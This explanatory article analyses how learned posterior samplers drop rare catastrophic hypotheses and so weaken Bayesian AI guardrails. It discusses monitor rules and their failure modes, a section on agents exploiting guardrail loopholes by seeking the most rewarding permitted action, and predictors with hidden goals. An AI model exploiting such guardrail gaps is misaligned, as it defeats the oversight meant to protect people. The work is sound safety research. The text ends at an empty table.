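# Mode dropping of rare catastrophic hypotheses by learned posterior samplers

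## What learned posterior samplers do and what dropping a hypothesis means

A learned posterior sampler is a neural network that draws hypotheses about how the world works, ideally each with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. Researchers have proposed such samplers as the core of AI guardrails, which block an action when its estimated chance of causing harm is too high. A known fault of these networks is mode dropping, in which the network gives a hypothesis, or a cluster of similar ones, far less probability than the posterior does, or even none. If the dropped hypothesis is the one that predicts disaster, the guardrail can allow an action it should block.

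Suppose three theories, A, B and C, have posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. An AI agent proposes an action that would cause severe harm with probability 0.0001 under A or B, and 0.9 under C. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.60 × 0.0001 + 0.39 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.0091. If a trained sampler instead gives C a probability of 0.000001 and divides the rest between A and B in the right proportion, the average falls to about 0.0001, ninety times lower. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would block the action using the correct posterior but allow it using the sampler's probabilities.

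Almost all of the correct estimate comes from theory C, which is 99% likely to be false. The sampler almost never draws C, but its other probabilities are nearly right. It gives A 0.606 instead of 0.60 and B 0.394 instead of 0.39, errors that few people would think worth fixing. Drawing more samples hardly helps. A thousand draws from the exact posterior include C about ten times, while a thousand draws from this sampler have about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

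### The proposal behind the example

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals in the world. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, in proportion to their posterior probability. Its inference machine, a second neural network, answers questions by averaging over those theories.

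As a guardrail, the system checks another AI's actions before they take effect. Because "harm" is ambiguous, the theory generator first generates the plausible readings of the safety rule. The inference machine then estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing language model to generate the explanatory hypotheses. Their long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch on a Bayesian objective. The nonprofit LawZero published a safety argument for this programme in 2026.

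Considering many theories guards against overconfidence. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and only one of them predicts harm. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training rewards only fit, so a network can put all its probability on the harmless explanation and score just as well as if it had kept both. Averaging over the posterior avoids that arbitrary choice. A sampler that has dropped C brings back the overconfidence that the system was designed to remove.

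### Bayes' rule over theories

Bayes' rule fixes the weight of each theory. Write $h$ for a theory and $D$ for the data:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

The prior $P(h)$ is the theory's probability before the data. In the Scientist AI design, it falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits divide the prior by 1,024. The likelihood $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability the theory gives the data. Suppose theories A, B and C have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and likelihoods of 0.012, 0.013 and 0.0005. The products are 0.006, 0.0039 and 0.0001. Their sum, 0.01, is the normalising constant, usually written $Z$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

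Posterior predictive harm, the figure of 0.0091 above, is the average of the theories' harm probabilities for an action $a$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)$$

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a concrete example of what these symbols can mean in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. A theory can be a model of which state of the world follows from which action, and its harm probability is then the chance that the next state is harmful. They test guardrails in a toy world where each theory is a string of ten binary digits, which gives 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to update one by one.

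Realistic lists of theories are much longer. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, with no cycles. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, enumerated all of them to get an exact posterior, and put the limit of that method at five variables. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> graphs. A full theory also needs numbers for how strongly each cause acts; *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) describes a single network that samples the graph and those numbers together. The denominator sums over every possible theory, so nobody can compute it.

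Scoring a given theory is often still easy, since it only requires multiplying the theory's prior by its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues compare finding all the high-scoring theories to a visually impaired person using an altimeter to find all the mountains in the world. The altimeter shows the height of the spot where the person is standing but not where other mountains are, so the person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

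### Markov chains and variational inference

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the older method for sampling from a posterior without knowing $Z$. The chain starts at some theory, repeatedly proposes a small random change, such as adding or removing one arrow of a causal graph, and accepts or rejects it using a rule that favours higher scores. The rule uses only the ratio of the new score to the old one, so $Z$ cancels. If it runs long enough, the chain visits each theory in proportion to its posterior probability.

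An MCMC chain may need a very long run, because two good theories can differ in many arrows, with only bad theories between them. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) explains that a chain can take exponentially long to cross such a gap when the modes are small and far apart. A chain that starts near A may therefore stay near A for its whole run and never reach C. So MCMC can also drop a rare catastrophic hypothesis, and a guardrail that used it would have to wait for a long run whenever it needed fresh samples.

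Variational inference turns sampling into optimisation. One chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, for instance all those that a given neural network can express, and searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior $p$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{p(h)} \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_h p(h)\log\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}$$

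Reverse and forward KL are both zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical. Reverse KL averages the mismatch over the sampler's draws, while forward KL averages it over draws from the posterior. For the faulty sampler in the example, reverse KL is about 0.010 and forward KL about 0.082, using natural logarithms. If the sampler's probability for C falls from one in a million to zero, reverse KL rises by about 0.00001, but forward KL becomes infinite.

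Forward KL looks like the obvious choice for safety, but estimating it directly takes draws from the posterior, which are exactly what is missing. Reverse KL needs only the sampler's draws and the easy score, because the unknown $Z$ adds a constant that does not affect the search. Standard variational inference therefore minimises reverse KL, and Jain and colleagues blame that choice for its habit of dropping most modes of the posterior. (The labels are easy to mix up: the same paper calls this divergence "reverse" in one section and "forward" in another.)

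Training a network in this way is a form of amortized inference, because the search happens once, during training, and each later draw takes little compute. Draws need to be fast when a guardrail has to judge every action of a busy agent. Bengio and colleagues choose a neural network over MCMC partly for this speed and partly because MCMC moves slowly between modes.

### How a GFlowNet builds a hypothesis

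The Scientist AI proposal relies on a sampler called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score, called the reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the fully trained network samples from the posterior.

In the version for causal graphs by Deleu and colleagues, the states are graphs, starting from one with no arrows. At each step a neural network, the forward policy $P_F$, takes the current graph as input and gives a probability to every arrow it could add and to stopping. A filter rules out arrows that would create a cycle. Once the network stops, the graph is complete and has a reward. Every new sample starts from the empty graph, so the sampler doesn't have to pass through low-probability graphs to get from one mode to another.

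A graph with $k$ arrows can be built in $k!$ different orders, which for ten arrows is more than 3.6 million. The probability of drawing the graph is the sum of the probabilities of all these paths, which is impractical to compute during training. The backward policy $P_B$ avoids the need for this sum. For any state, it gives a probability to each state that could have come just before, and so it divides the reward of a finished graph among the paths that lead there. A common choice is to give all possible predecessors equal probability. The sampler also learns a single number, $Z$, which should end up equal to the total reward of all objects. In a network of pipes, $Z$ would be the amount of water entering at the start, the forward policy would be the share that goes down each pipe, and the reward would be the amount that should come out at each end.

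Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, combine these parts into one loss for a whole path from the initial state $s_0$ to the finished object $h = s_n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB} = \left(\log \frac{Z\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(h)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

The numerator is the flow that the model sends along the path, and the denominator is the flow that the reward requires. Each training step samples a path, computes the loss, and adjusts the networks and $Z$ to reduce it. If the loss is zero on every path, the sampler is exact. This is because zero loss makes the numerator and denominator equal on each path, so their sums over all paths that end in $h$ are also equal. The backward probabilities sum to one, so $Z$ times the probability of drawing $h$ equals $R(h)$. That probability is therefore $R(h)/Z$, which for this reward is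 the posterior.

In the running example, with one path to each theory and the correct $Z$ of 0.01, the formula gives a loss of about 0.0001 on the path to A. On the path to C, the loss is the square of log(0.01 × 0.000001 / 0.0001), or about 85. The loss is thus very sensitive to the missing theory, provided that training ever computes it on that path. The guarantee by Whitammer and colleagues requires that the training policy have full support, meaning a non-zero chance of choosing every path, and that training reach a perfect minimum of the average loss. A sampler that trains on its own draws has a non-zero chance of visiting C, but that chance is one in a million per draw.

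A GFlowNet can train on paths other than its own draws, because its loss is valid on any path. Whether this helps with mode dropping depends on which paths are chosen, so Jain and colleagues gave the method itself too much credit when they claimed in 2023, on this ground, that GFlowNets address the mode dropping of MCMC and variational inference. Whitammer and colleagues prove that when the backward policy is fixed and the paths come from the network's own forward policy, the expected gradient of trajectory balance equals the gradient of a reverse KL divergence between paths, up to a constant factor. A GFlowNet trained this way is, on average, doing ordinary variational inference.

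The results on causal graphs are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about rare theories. On five variables, over 20 different true graphs, Deleu and colleagues compared their sampler with the exact posterior and found a strong correlation in the probabilities of individual arrows, directed paths and similar features. Each of those probabilities is a sum over many graphs, so dropping a single graph that holds 1% of the posterior would change each of them by at most about one percentage point. They also tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells. The samples covered many groups of equivalent graphs rather than just one, but the best-scoring group scored lower than the best that a simple MCMC method found on the same data. This may be due to chance in sampling or to imperfect training, and the comparison doesn't show which.

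### Guessing at modes nobody has visited

The main hope for learned samplers is that they will generalise. An MCMC run keeps nothing from the theories it tries and rejects, while a network can learn from all of them. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a landscape that has three known peaks at three corners of a regular grid. A learner that has picked up the pattern may put probability on the fourth corner before anyone has looked there. A standard GFlowNet test problem, which Whitammer and colleagues also use, is a similar grid with a peak near every corner and wide stretches of low reward between them.

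Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) explain in *GFlowNet Foundations* that this hope depends on the modes sharing structure that a learner could pick up. Without such structure, training the network is as intractable as running the Markov chain, so the computation moves from sampling to training but does not shrink.

Whether the network can guess C, like the fourth corner of a grid, depends on what C is. If C is theory A with one added mechanism, such as a chemical reaction that starts only above a certain temperature, a network that has learned to add such mechanisms to other theories could plausibly find it. But if C rests on concepts that appear in neither A nor B, good performance on A and B is no evidence about C. Evenly spaced peaks on a grid are an easy test, and nobody has shown that catastrophic hypotheses about the real world are arranged so regularly. In early 2025, the Scientist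 AI paper noted that researchers had tried these methods only on small, domain-specific theories.

### Dropped, underrated or absent

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, sorts the errors of a learned sampler by how much they threaten safety. Slightly wrong probabilities can be measured during training and allowed for with a margin. Spurious modes, which are wrong theories that the network gives significant probability, mostly make a guardrail too cautious. Training tends to catch them, since the network samples them and they can then be checked against the data. Missing modes are "the really serious danger". Sampling does not reveal them, because the network hardly ever samples a theory it has dropped. Bengio is referring to theories with a high posterior probability, but losing C, which has a probability of only 0.01, was enough to reverse the decision.

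A guardrail can also underestimate the harm from an action when its sampler works perfectly. From outside, this looks the same as a sampler failure, because in both cases the guardrail produces a low harm estimate and permits the action, but the two problems have different causes and need different fixes.

C may be absent from the hypothesis space. If the language for writing theories cannot express C, its prior is zero, and its posterior stays zero whatever the data. The guarantees in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues all assume that the true theory has a non-zero prior. If it does not, and the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the available theories closest to the true distribution of the data. Those theories can still be badly wrong about an action that nobody has tried. The solution is a richer language, and Bengio suggests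 computer programs of unlimited length.

C may also be present and true but have too low an exact posterior because the data happened to be misleading. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. C has a prior of 0.2, so if C is true, the chance that its exact posterior ever drops below 0.000001 is at most five in a million. The bound is much weaker for complicated theories. A theory that takes 30 bits to write down has a prior of about one in a billion, and 5% of that is about one in 20 billion, which is too low a floor to be useful. Faulty records are a worse problem because they break the assumption that the true theory produced the data. For example, one theory might predict harm and another might predict recorded harm. The two agree until the recording first fails,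 and from then on the evidence favours the wrong one. Better data and a better prior can help with these problems, but a better sampler cannot.

In the remaining case, mode dropping, C is in the space and the exact posterior gives it 0.01, but the sampler gives it 0.000001. A dropped hypothesis is an example of what Bengio and colleagues call "computational uncertainty", meaning error that more computation, rather than more data, can reduce. The error is easy to check once someone has thought of C. Multiplying C's prior by its likelihood gives 0.0001, against 0.006 for A, so C should turn up once for every 60 draws of A. The sampler produces it once for every 600,000.

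## How rare a hypothesis can be and still decide whether an action is safe

How the guardrail uses hypotheses determines which ones the sampler must keep. Losing a hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in a million usually makes little difference to a guardrail that averages over all hypotheses. But if the guardrail acts on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, losing that hypothesis can cut its harm estimate from near certainty to almost zero.

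Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain the choice with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' harm estimates amounts to a vote, which can approve a disaster if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate avoids this, since the correct member's estimate cannot exceed it. Real theories are not equally plausible, though, so a usable rule must also specify how implausible a theory has to be before the guardrail ignores it.

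### Averaging, or acting on a cautious theory

The averaging rule blocks an action when its posterior predictive probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare it with two cautious-theory rules, which take the harm probability from a single pessimistic theory.

The posterior-times-harm rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm probability it gives the action, and picks the theory with the largest product:

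$$\tilde{h} = \arg\max_h \; P(h \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)$$

The guardrail blocks the action if the harm probability under $\tilde{h}$, the theory the rule picks, exceeds the threshold. The posterior affects only which theory the rule picks, so the guardrail applies the same test whether that theory has a posterior of 0.01 or 0.99.

The plausible-set rule first sorts the theories from most to least probable, $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including that theory:

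$$S_\alpha = \Big\{ h_n : P(h_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(h_m \mid D) \Big\}$$

The harm estimate is the highest harm probability that any theory in $S_\alpha$ assigns to the action. With α = 1, the set normally contains only the most probable theory, and it grows as α shrinks. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, because the running total never exceeds 1.

### Why the cautious rules come with guarantees

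Both cautious-theory rules come with a proof that, under certain conditions, their harm estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. The proofs assume that the posterior is exact and that the true theory is on the list with a non-zero prior.

For the posterior-times-harm rule, the observations must also be independent draws from a fixed source, and no two theories may give the observations the same distribution. A theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, the theory the rule picks has a posterior no higher than the true theory's but a product of posterior and harm probability at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as large too.

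The proof does not give the amount of data needed. Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the log of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's by, on average, the KL divergence between the two theories. Suppose the true theory takes 30 more bits to write down than a rival, and each observation adds an average of 0.001 to the natural log of that ratio. It then takes about 21,000 observations to make up for the true theory's lower prior. If two theories agree about everything in the data and disagree only about an action nobody has tried, no amount of such data can distinguish them. The proof excludes these pairs by assumption, but they are a large part of what a guardrail has to handle.

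The plausible-set rule does not need independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions change what it observes next. Its proof uses the lower bound described earlier, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The bound holds because, if the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding. Such a stock has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its price by 20, since otherwise buying it and waiting for that price would be profitable on average. Likewise, the inverse posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, which is the same as the posterior falling to a twentieth of the prior.

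If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior stays above α, so the theory stays in the plausible set. The maximum harm probability over that set is then at least the true theory's own harm probability.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the floor can't be raised much. Their counterexample, with numbers close to those of the running example, has a true theory with a prior of 0.2 and a single rival with a prior of 0.8. The first observation has a probability of 0.05 under the true theory and 1 under the rival. If it occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.012, and no later data can raise it again because the two theories agree about everything afterwards. A catastrophic hypothesis can therefore be true even when one unlucky observation has left its posterior near 0.01.

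Nobody knows the prior of the true theory in advance, so choosing α means guessing how complicated that theory might be. If theory C is true, its prior of 0.2 makes α = 0.01 safe at any δ above 0.05. If the earlier 30-bit theory is true, a δ of 0.05 requires an α below about one in 20 billion.

The paper also gives a weaker bound that doesn't require building the set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, with C true and δ = 0.05, it is 0.009 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.9, which happens to equal the true probability of harm. For a true theory with a 30-bit description, it would be about 193 million, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

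### The example under each rule

Theories A, B and C have posteriors of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and they give the proposed action harm probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.9. The threshold for blocking the action is 0.001. With the exact posterior, every rule blocks it. Posterior predictive harm is about 0.0091. The posterior-times-harm rule selects C, whose product is 0.009, compared with 0.00006 for A and 0.000039 for B, and uses C's harm probability of 0.9. The plausible-set rule also gives 0.9 if α is at most 0.01, because the set then contains C.

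If the sampler gives C a probability of 0.000001 and the guardrail relies on that number, every rule allows the action. The average falls to about 0.0001. C's product falls to 0.0000009, well below A's, so the posterior-times-harm rule picks A. C also drops out of the plausible set at any α above 0.000001, which leaves a maximum of 0.0001.

How far C's probability can fall before the decision changes differs a great deal between the rules:

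| Rule | Estimate with the exact posterior | Estimate after dropping C | Lowest probability of C at which the guardrail still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | about 0.001 |
| Posterior times harm | 0.9 | 0.0001 | about 0.00007 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The strictness of the plausible-set rule depends almost entirely on α, so it is not always more cautious than the averaging rule. If C had a posterior of 0.005, the averaging rule would estimate the harm at about 0.0046 and block the action, while the plausible-set rule with α = 0.01 would exclude C and allow the action.

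### How much a missing hypothesis can change the estimate

Suppose a sampler drops a hypothesis with posterior mass ε and scales up the others so that their masses sum to 1. The posterior predictive probability of harm then changes by ε times the difference between the harm probability under the dropped hypothesis and the average harm probability under the rest. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the change is at most ε. For C it is 0.01 × 0.8999, or about 0.009.

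Under the averaging rule, a single hypothesis with a mass well below the threshold can change the decision only if the other hypotheses already bring the estimate to within that mass of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.001, dropping a hypothesis with a mass of 0.00001 can change the decision only if the others bring the estimate to at least 0.00099. Dropping a hypothesis is therefore most worrying when its mass is near or above the threshold.

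The limit applies to one hypothesis at a time, and small losses can add up. Write $p$ for the posterior and $q$ for the sampler's distribution. For any action, the amount by which the sampler underestimates harm satisfies

$$\sum_h \big(p(h) - q(h)\big)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D) \;\le\; \sum_{h:\,p(h) > q(h)} \big(p(h) - q(h)\big)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)$$

The right-hand side is the harm-weighted missing mass. It includes only the hypotheses that the sampler under-weights, weighting each by the probability of harm it assigns to the action. Without the harm probabilities, the sum is the plain missing mass, which is at least as large and does not depend on the action.

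Suppose C is a family of 1,000 variants that differ in a minor detail, each with a posterior of 0.00001. Losing one of them changes the average by about 0.000009, which is negligible, but losing them all changes it by 0.009, as before. The cautious-theory rules handle this family badly even with an exact posterior. Both allow the action that the averaging rule blocks, because no variant reaches α = 0.01 and each has a smaller product than A. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because each variant would have a prior of only about 0.0002, and α = 0.01 would be far too high for the guarantee to apply. But in practice the cautious-theory rules, unlike the averaging rule, depend on how finely the hypothesis language divides up the possibilities.

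Dropping a single hypothesis can lower a cautious-theory rule's harm estimate by almost 1. The hypothesis needs only a posterior just above α and a harm probability near 1, with every other plausible theory predicting safety. A tiny ε does not prevent this, because the rule never multiplies the harm probability by the posterior.

The newest version of the design uses a variant of averaging. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. Suppose this guardrail evaluated the action in the running example, and abstaining carried a harm probability of 0.0001. The log-odds would rise by about 4.5 with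 C, a roughly ninety-fold increase in the odds of harm, and by about 0.009 without C.

Because this rule is relative, a hypothesis too rare to matter under a fixed threshold can still matter. Suppose abstaining carried a risk of one in a million, and most theories gave the action the same risk. A hypothesis with a posterior of only 0.00001 that made harm nearly certain would then raise the odds of harm from acting to about 11 times the odds from abstaining. With a fixed threshold of 0.001, the same hypothesis would make no difference. Bengio and colleagues clip extreme probabilities to a fixed minimum before taking log-odds, which limits how rare a hypothesis can be and still count.

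### Can a guardrail ignore very unlikely hypotheses?

If a sampler loses a single theory with a posterior of one in a million, the loss does not matter under an averaging rule with a threshold of 0.001, because the theory is almost certainly false.

The threshold has to depend on how bad the harm is. All of these rules treat harm as a yes-or-no event, so severity enters only through the definition of harm and the threshold. Suppose a company accepts a one in a thousand chance of an accident that costs a million dollars, an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. For a disaster that costs a trillion dollars, it would need a threshold of one in a billion to keep the same expected loss. A hypothesis with a posterior of one in a million could then block an action on its own, since its posterior is a thousand times the threshold.

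A hypothesis can also have a low posterior simply because it takes many bits to write down, even though no observation so far bears on it. For the earlier pair of theories about harm and recorded harm, the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors until the recording first fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories while the records are sound. If the correct theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, a guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, but only if the sampler has kept that theory without any reason in the data to prefer it.

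Taken to the extreme, this reply would make the guardrail block every action, because a theory under which every past action was safe and the next one is a disaster fits any dataset. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. Some simple theories will predict harm from harmless actions however much data arrives, and nobody has shown how to limit how much this hampers the agent. One idea they mention is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. For now, every guardrail has to ignore hypotheses below some level of probability. Its designers should choose that level deliberately, through the threshold or α, and the sampler has to be reliable down to it. Mode dropping sets the level by accident, at a different value for each hypothesis.

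The threshold for one action does not by itself limit the risk of a long series. If each of a thousand actions has an independent 0.001 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63%. But if the whole risk comes from doubt about a single theory, repetition adds little. Suppose an action is certain to cause harm under a theory with a posterior of 0.001, and is safe otherwise. Repeating it a thousand times leaves the total risk at 0.001, because the theory is either true for all the repetitions or false for all of them. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition that designers have to check or assume, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious effect.

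### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a toy world, a "bandit" with ten arms that each give a random reward when pulled. Each arm has a description the agent can see, which is a list of ten random binary digits. A single hidden list of ten binary digits determines how much each arm pays on average. The agent and the guardrail have to infer this hidden list, and each of its 1,024 possible values is a theory. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. That level equals the average payout one would expect from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The authors intend this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety.

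The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, and at each step the guardrail removes the arms it rejects. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The comparison also included a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true theory, to show how well a guardrail could do without uncertainty about it.

Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions when the threshold was low enough, but it allowed many at a threshold of 0.1. This is expected, because allowing a 10% risk up to 25 times gives up to a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The averaging rule led to no explosions at low thresholds but frequent explosions at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

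With α near 1, the plausible-set rule included few theories besides the most probable one, rejected few arms and allowed frequent explosions. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 the explosions came early enough to start reducing it. With α near 0, the rule rejected almost every arm, so both explosions and rewards were rare. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The posterior-times-harm rule was about as strict as the plausible-set rule with a small α, even though the bandit violates the conditions of the posterior-times-harm rule's proof.

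A separate test found that the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability more often than the proof guarantees, especially for large α. But most of the overestimates came from safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. Guardrail evaluations should therefore report errors on dangerous actions separately, since a good average can come entirely from the safe ones.

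The experiment did not test mode dropping, because the guardrails used the exact posterior, which gave every theory its correct weight. The results show how the rules trade safety against reward when inference is perfect. Deleting the true theory from the guardrail's list in some episodes, or dividing its weight by 10,000, would be an easy way to measure how much dropping hurts performance under each rule.

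### Why the plausible set is hard to find

Bengio and colleagues prefer the plausible-set rule to the weaker bound because its conclusion is much stronger. They add that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, whether with a trained network or with Monte Carlo methods.

A sampler can be close to the posterior overall and still miss members of the set, since a member may hold very little probability. Even a perfect sampler needs about 4.6/α draws to have a 99% chance of drawing a particular theory with posterior α, which is 460 draws for α = 0.01 and 4.6 million for α = 0.000001. The set can also be large. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.60, an inequality in the paper limits the set to 51 members when α = 0.01 but allows about half a million when α = 0.000001. The set depends only on the data, not on the action, so a guardrail could store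 it between decisions, but it would still have to check every member against each new action.

Matt MacDermott, who wrote the paper with Bengio and colleagues, said when it appeared that it assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, and agreed that obtaining one is probably the hard part. The paper's own list of open problems includes computing the posterior efficiently, for which the authors suggest amortized inference, and finding a cautious theory quickly enough to use at run time. For the latter they suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which concentrates draws on the highest-scoring theories. (Deliberately searching for harmful theories is also a way to test a sampler.)

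The list also includes problems other than sampling. A full theory of the world may be too large to handle, so the authors want bounds that work with partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They also need a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Finally, a trained network will make errors, and the guardrail has to correct for them conservatively, for instance with a safety margin. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic about these errors in the long run, because more computation brings the estimates closer to the true posterior without any new data. That claim is about the limit, so it can't be used to estimate how much computation would recover a particular rare hypothesis.

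### An agent that searches for permitted actions

In discussing approximation error, Bengio and colleagues also ask how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent can find them without intending to, just by looking for the most rewarding action that the guardrail will allow.

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions, of which only the ten most rewarding are harmful, and a guardrail blocks nine of those ten. An agent that chose at random from the 991 permitted actions would cause harm about once in a thousand choices, but one that always takes the most rewarding permitted action would choose the remaining harmful action every time. The guardrail's error rate is the same in both cases, and it would get an excellent score on almost any test that uses randomly chosen actions.

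A larger search makes this worse. If a guardrail misses each harmful action independently with a probability of 1%, an agent that can find 500 rewarding harmful actions has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. A dropped hypothesis is a more systematic weakness, because the guardrail then misses every action that is dangerous only under that hypothesis. If C is the theory that a certain chemical reaction runs out of control above some temperature, a guardrail whose sampler has dropped C will allow all the high-temperature processes, which may well be the most productive ones.

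Under the averaging rule, the sampler can underestimate the harm from any action by at most the total missing mass. For a typical action the error is much smaller, because most dropped hypotheses are irrelevant to it. A searching agent tends to push the error towards the maximum, since it favours actions whose dangers the sampler has dropped. A builder should therefore control the missing mass over all actions the agent might find, not only its average effect on ordinary ones. If the missing mass is 0.0005 and the threshold is 0.001, the posterior predictive harm of any permitted action is at most 0.0015, however hard the agent searches.

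This limit assumes that the agent has no relevant information that the guardrail lacks. If the agent has seen evidence for C that is missing from the guardrail's data, its choice of a high-temperature process is a sign that C may be true, and the guardrail's posterior for C is too low. The cautious-theory rules have no comparable limit, because even a small missing mass can contain the only plausible theory that predicts disaster.

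### One missing theory, many wrong answers

The 2026 safety argument mainly addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way over many questions, and that such predictors are extremely rare at any given level of training loss. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 100 errors with each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If one in a hundred predictors makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

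Dropping a hypothesis can make such errors depend on one another. Suppose the predictor has dropped the theory that long, flattering conversations gradually make some people ill. It could then approve most of the 10,000 harmful replies for that one reason, even if it has no goal and nothing else coordinates its errors. The probability of this outcome is roughly the probability of dropping the theory, which may not be small.

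LawZero states in its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. The paper likewise excludes harm from uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computation. A dropped hypothesis is hard to classify because it is an honest mistake that can produce coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that their argument weakens if the dangerous errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the predictor that barely affect its training loss. Dropping a rare hypothesis can be such a change. When the sampler in the running example drops C, its reverse KL rises from zero to only about 0.010.

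## How training loses a rare hypothesis

Training can lose theory C even when the network can represent the posterior exactly, because the loss barely changes when C disappears. Many samplers also learn from their own draws, so a theory they rarely draw gets few corrections, and they continue to draw it rarely.

### What a missing hypothesis costs

Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over the sampler's draws. If the sampler drops C and scales up A and B in proportion, q/p is 1/0.99 for both, so reverse KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In general, dropping hypotheses with a total mass of ε in this way gives a reverse KL of −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves a version of this for modes that do not overlap, and notes that reverse KL never directly penalises the omitted modes. The divergence comes entirely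 from the slight excess of probability on the remaining hypotheses.

A harmless error can increase the loss just as much. Suppose another sampler keeps C at 0.01 but gives A 0.67 instead of 0.60 and B 0.32 instead of 0.39. Its reverse KL is 0.0106, slightly higher than that of the sampler that drops C. Its harm estimate stays at 0.0091 because A and B assign the action the same harm probability. The sampler without C still scores better on reverse KL, which does not depend on harm probabilities.

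| Sampler's probabilities for A, B and C | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Harm estimate by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
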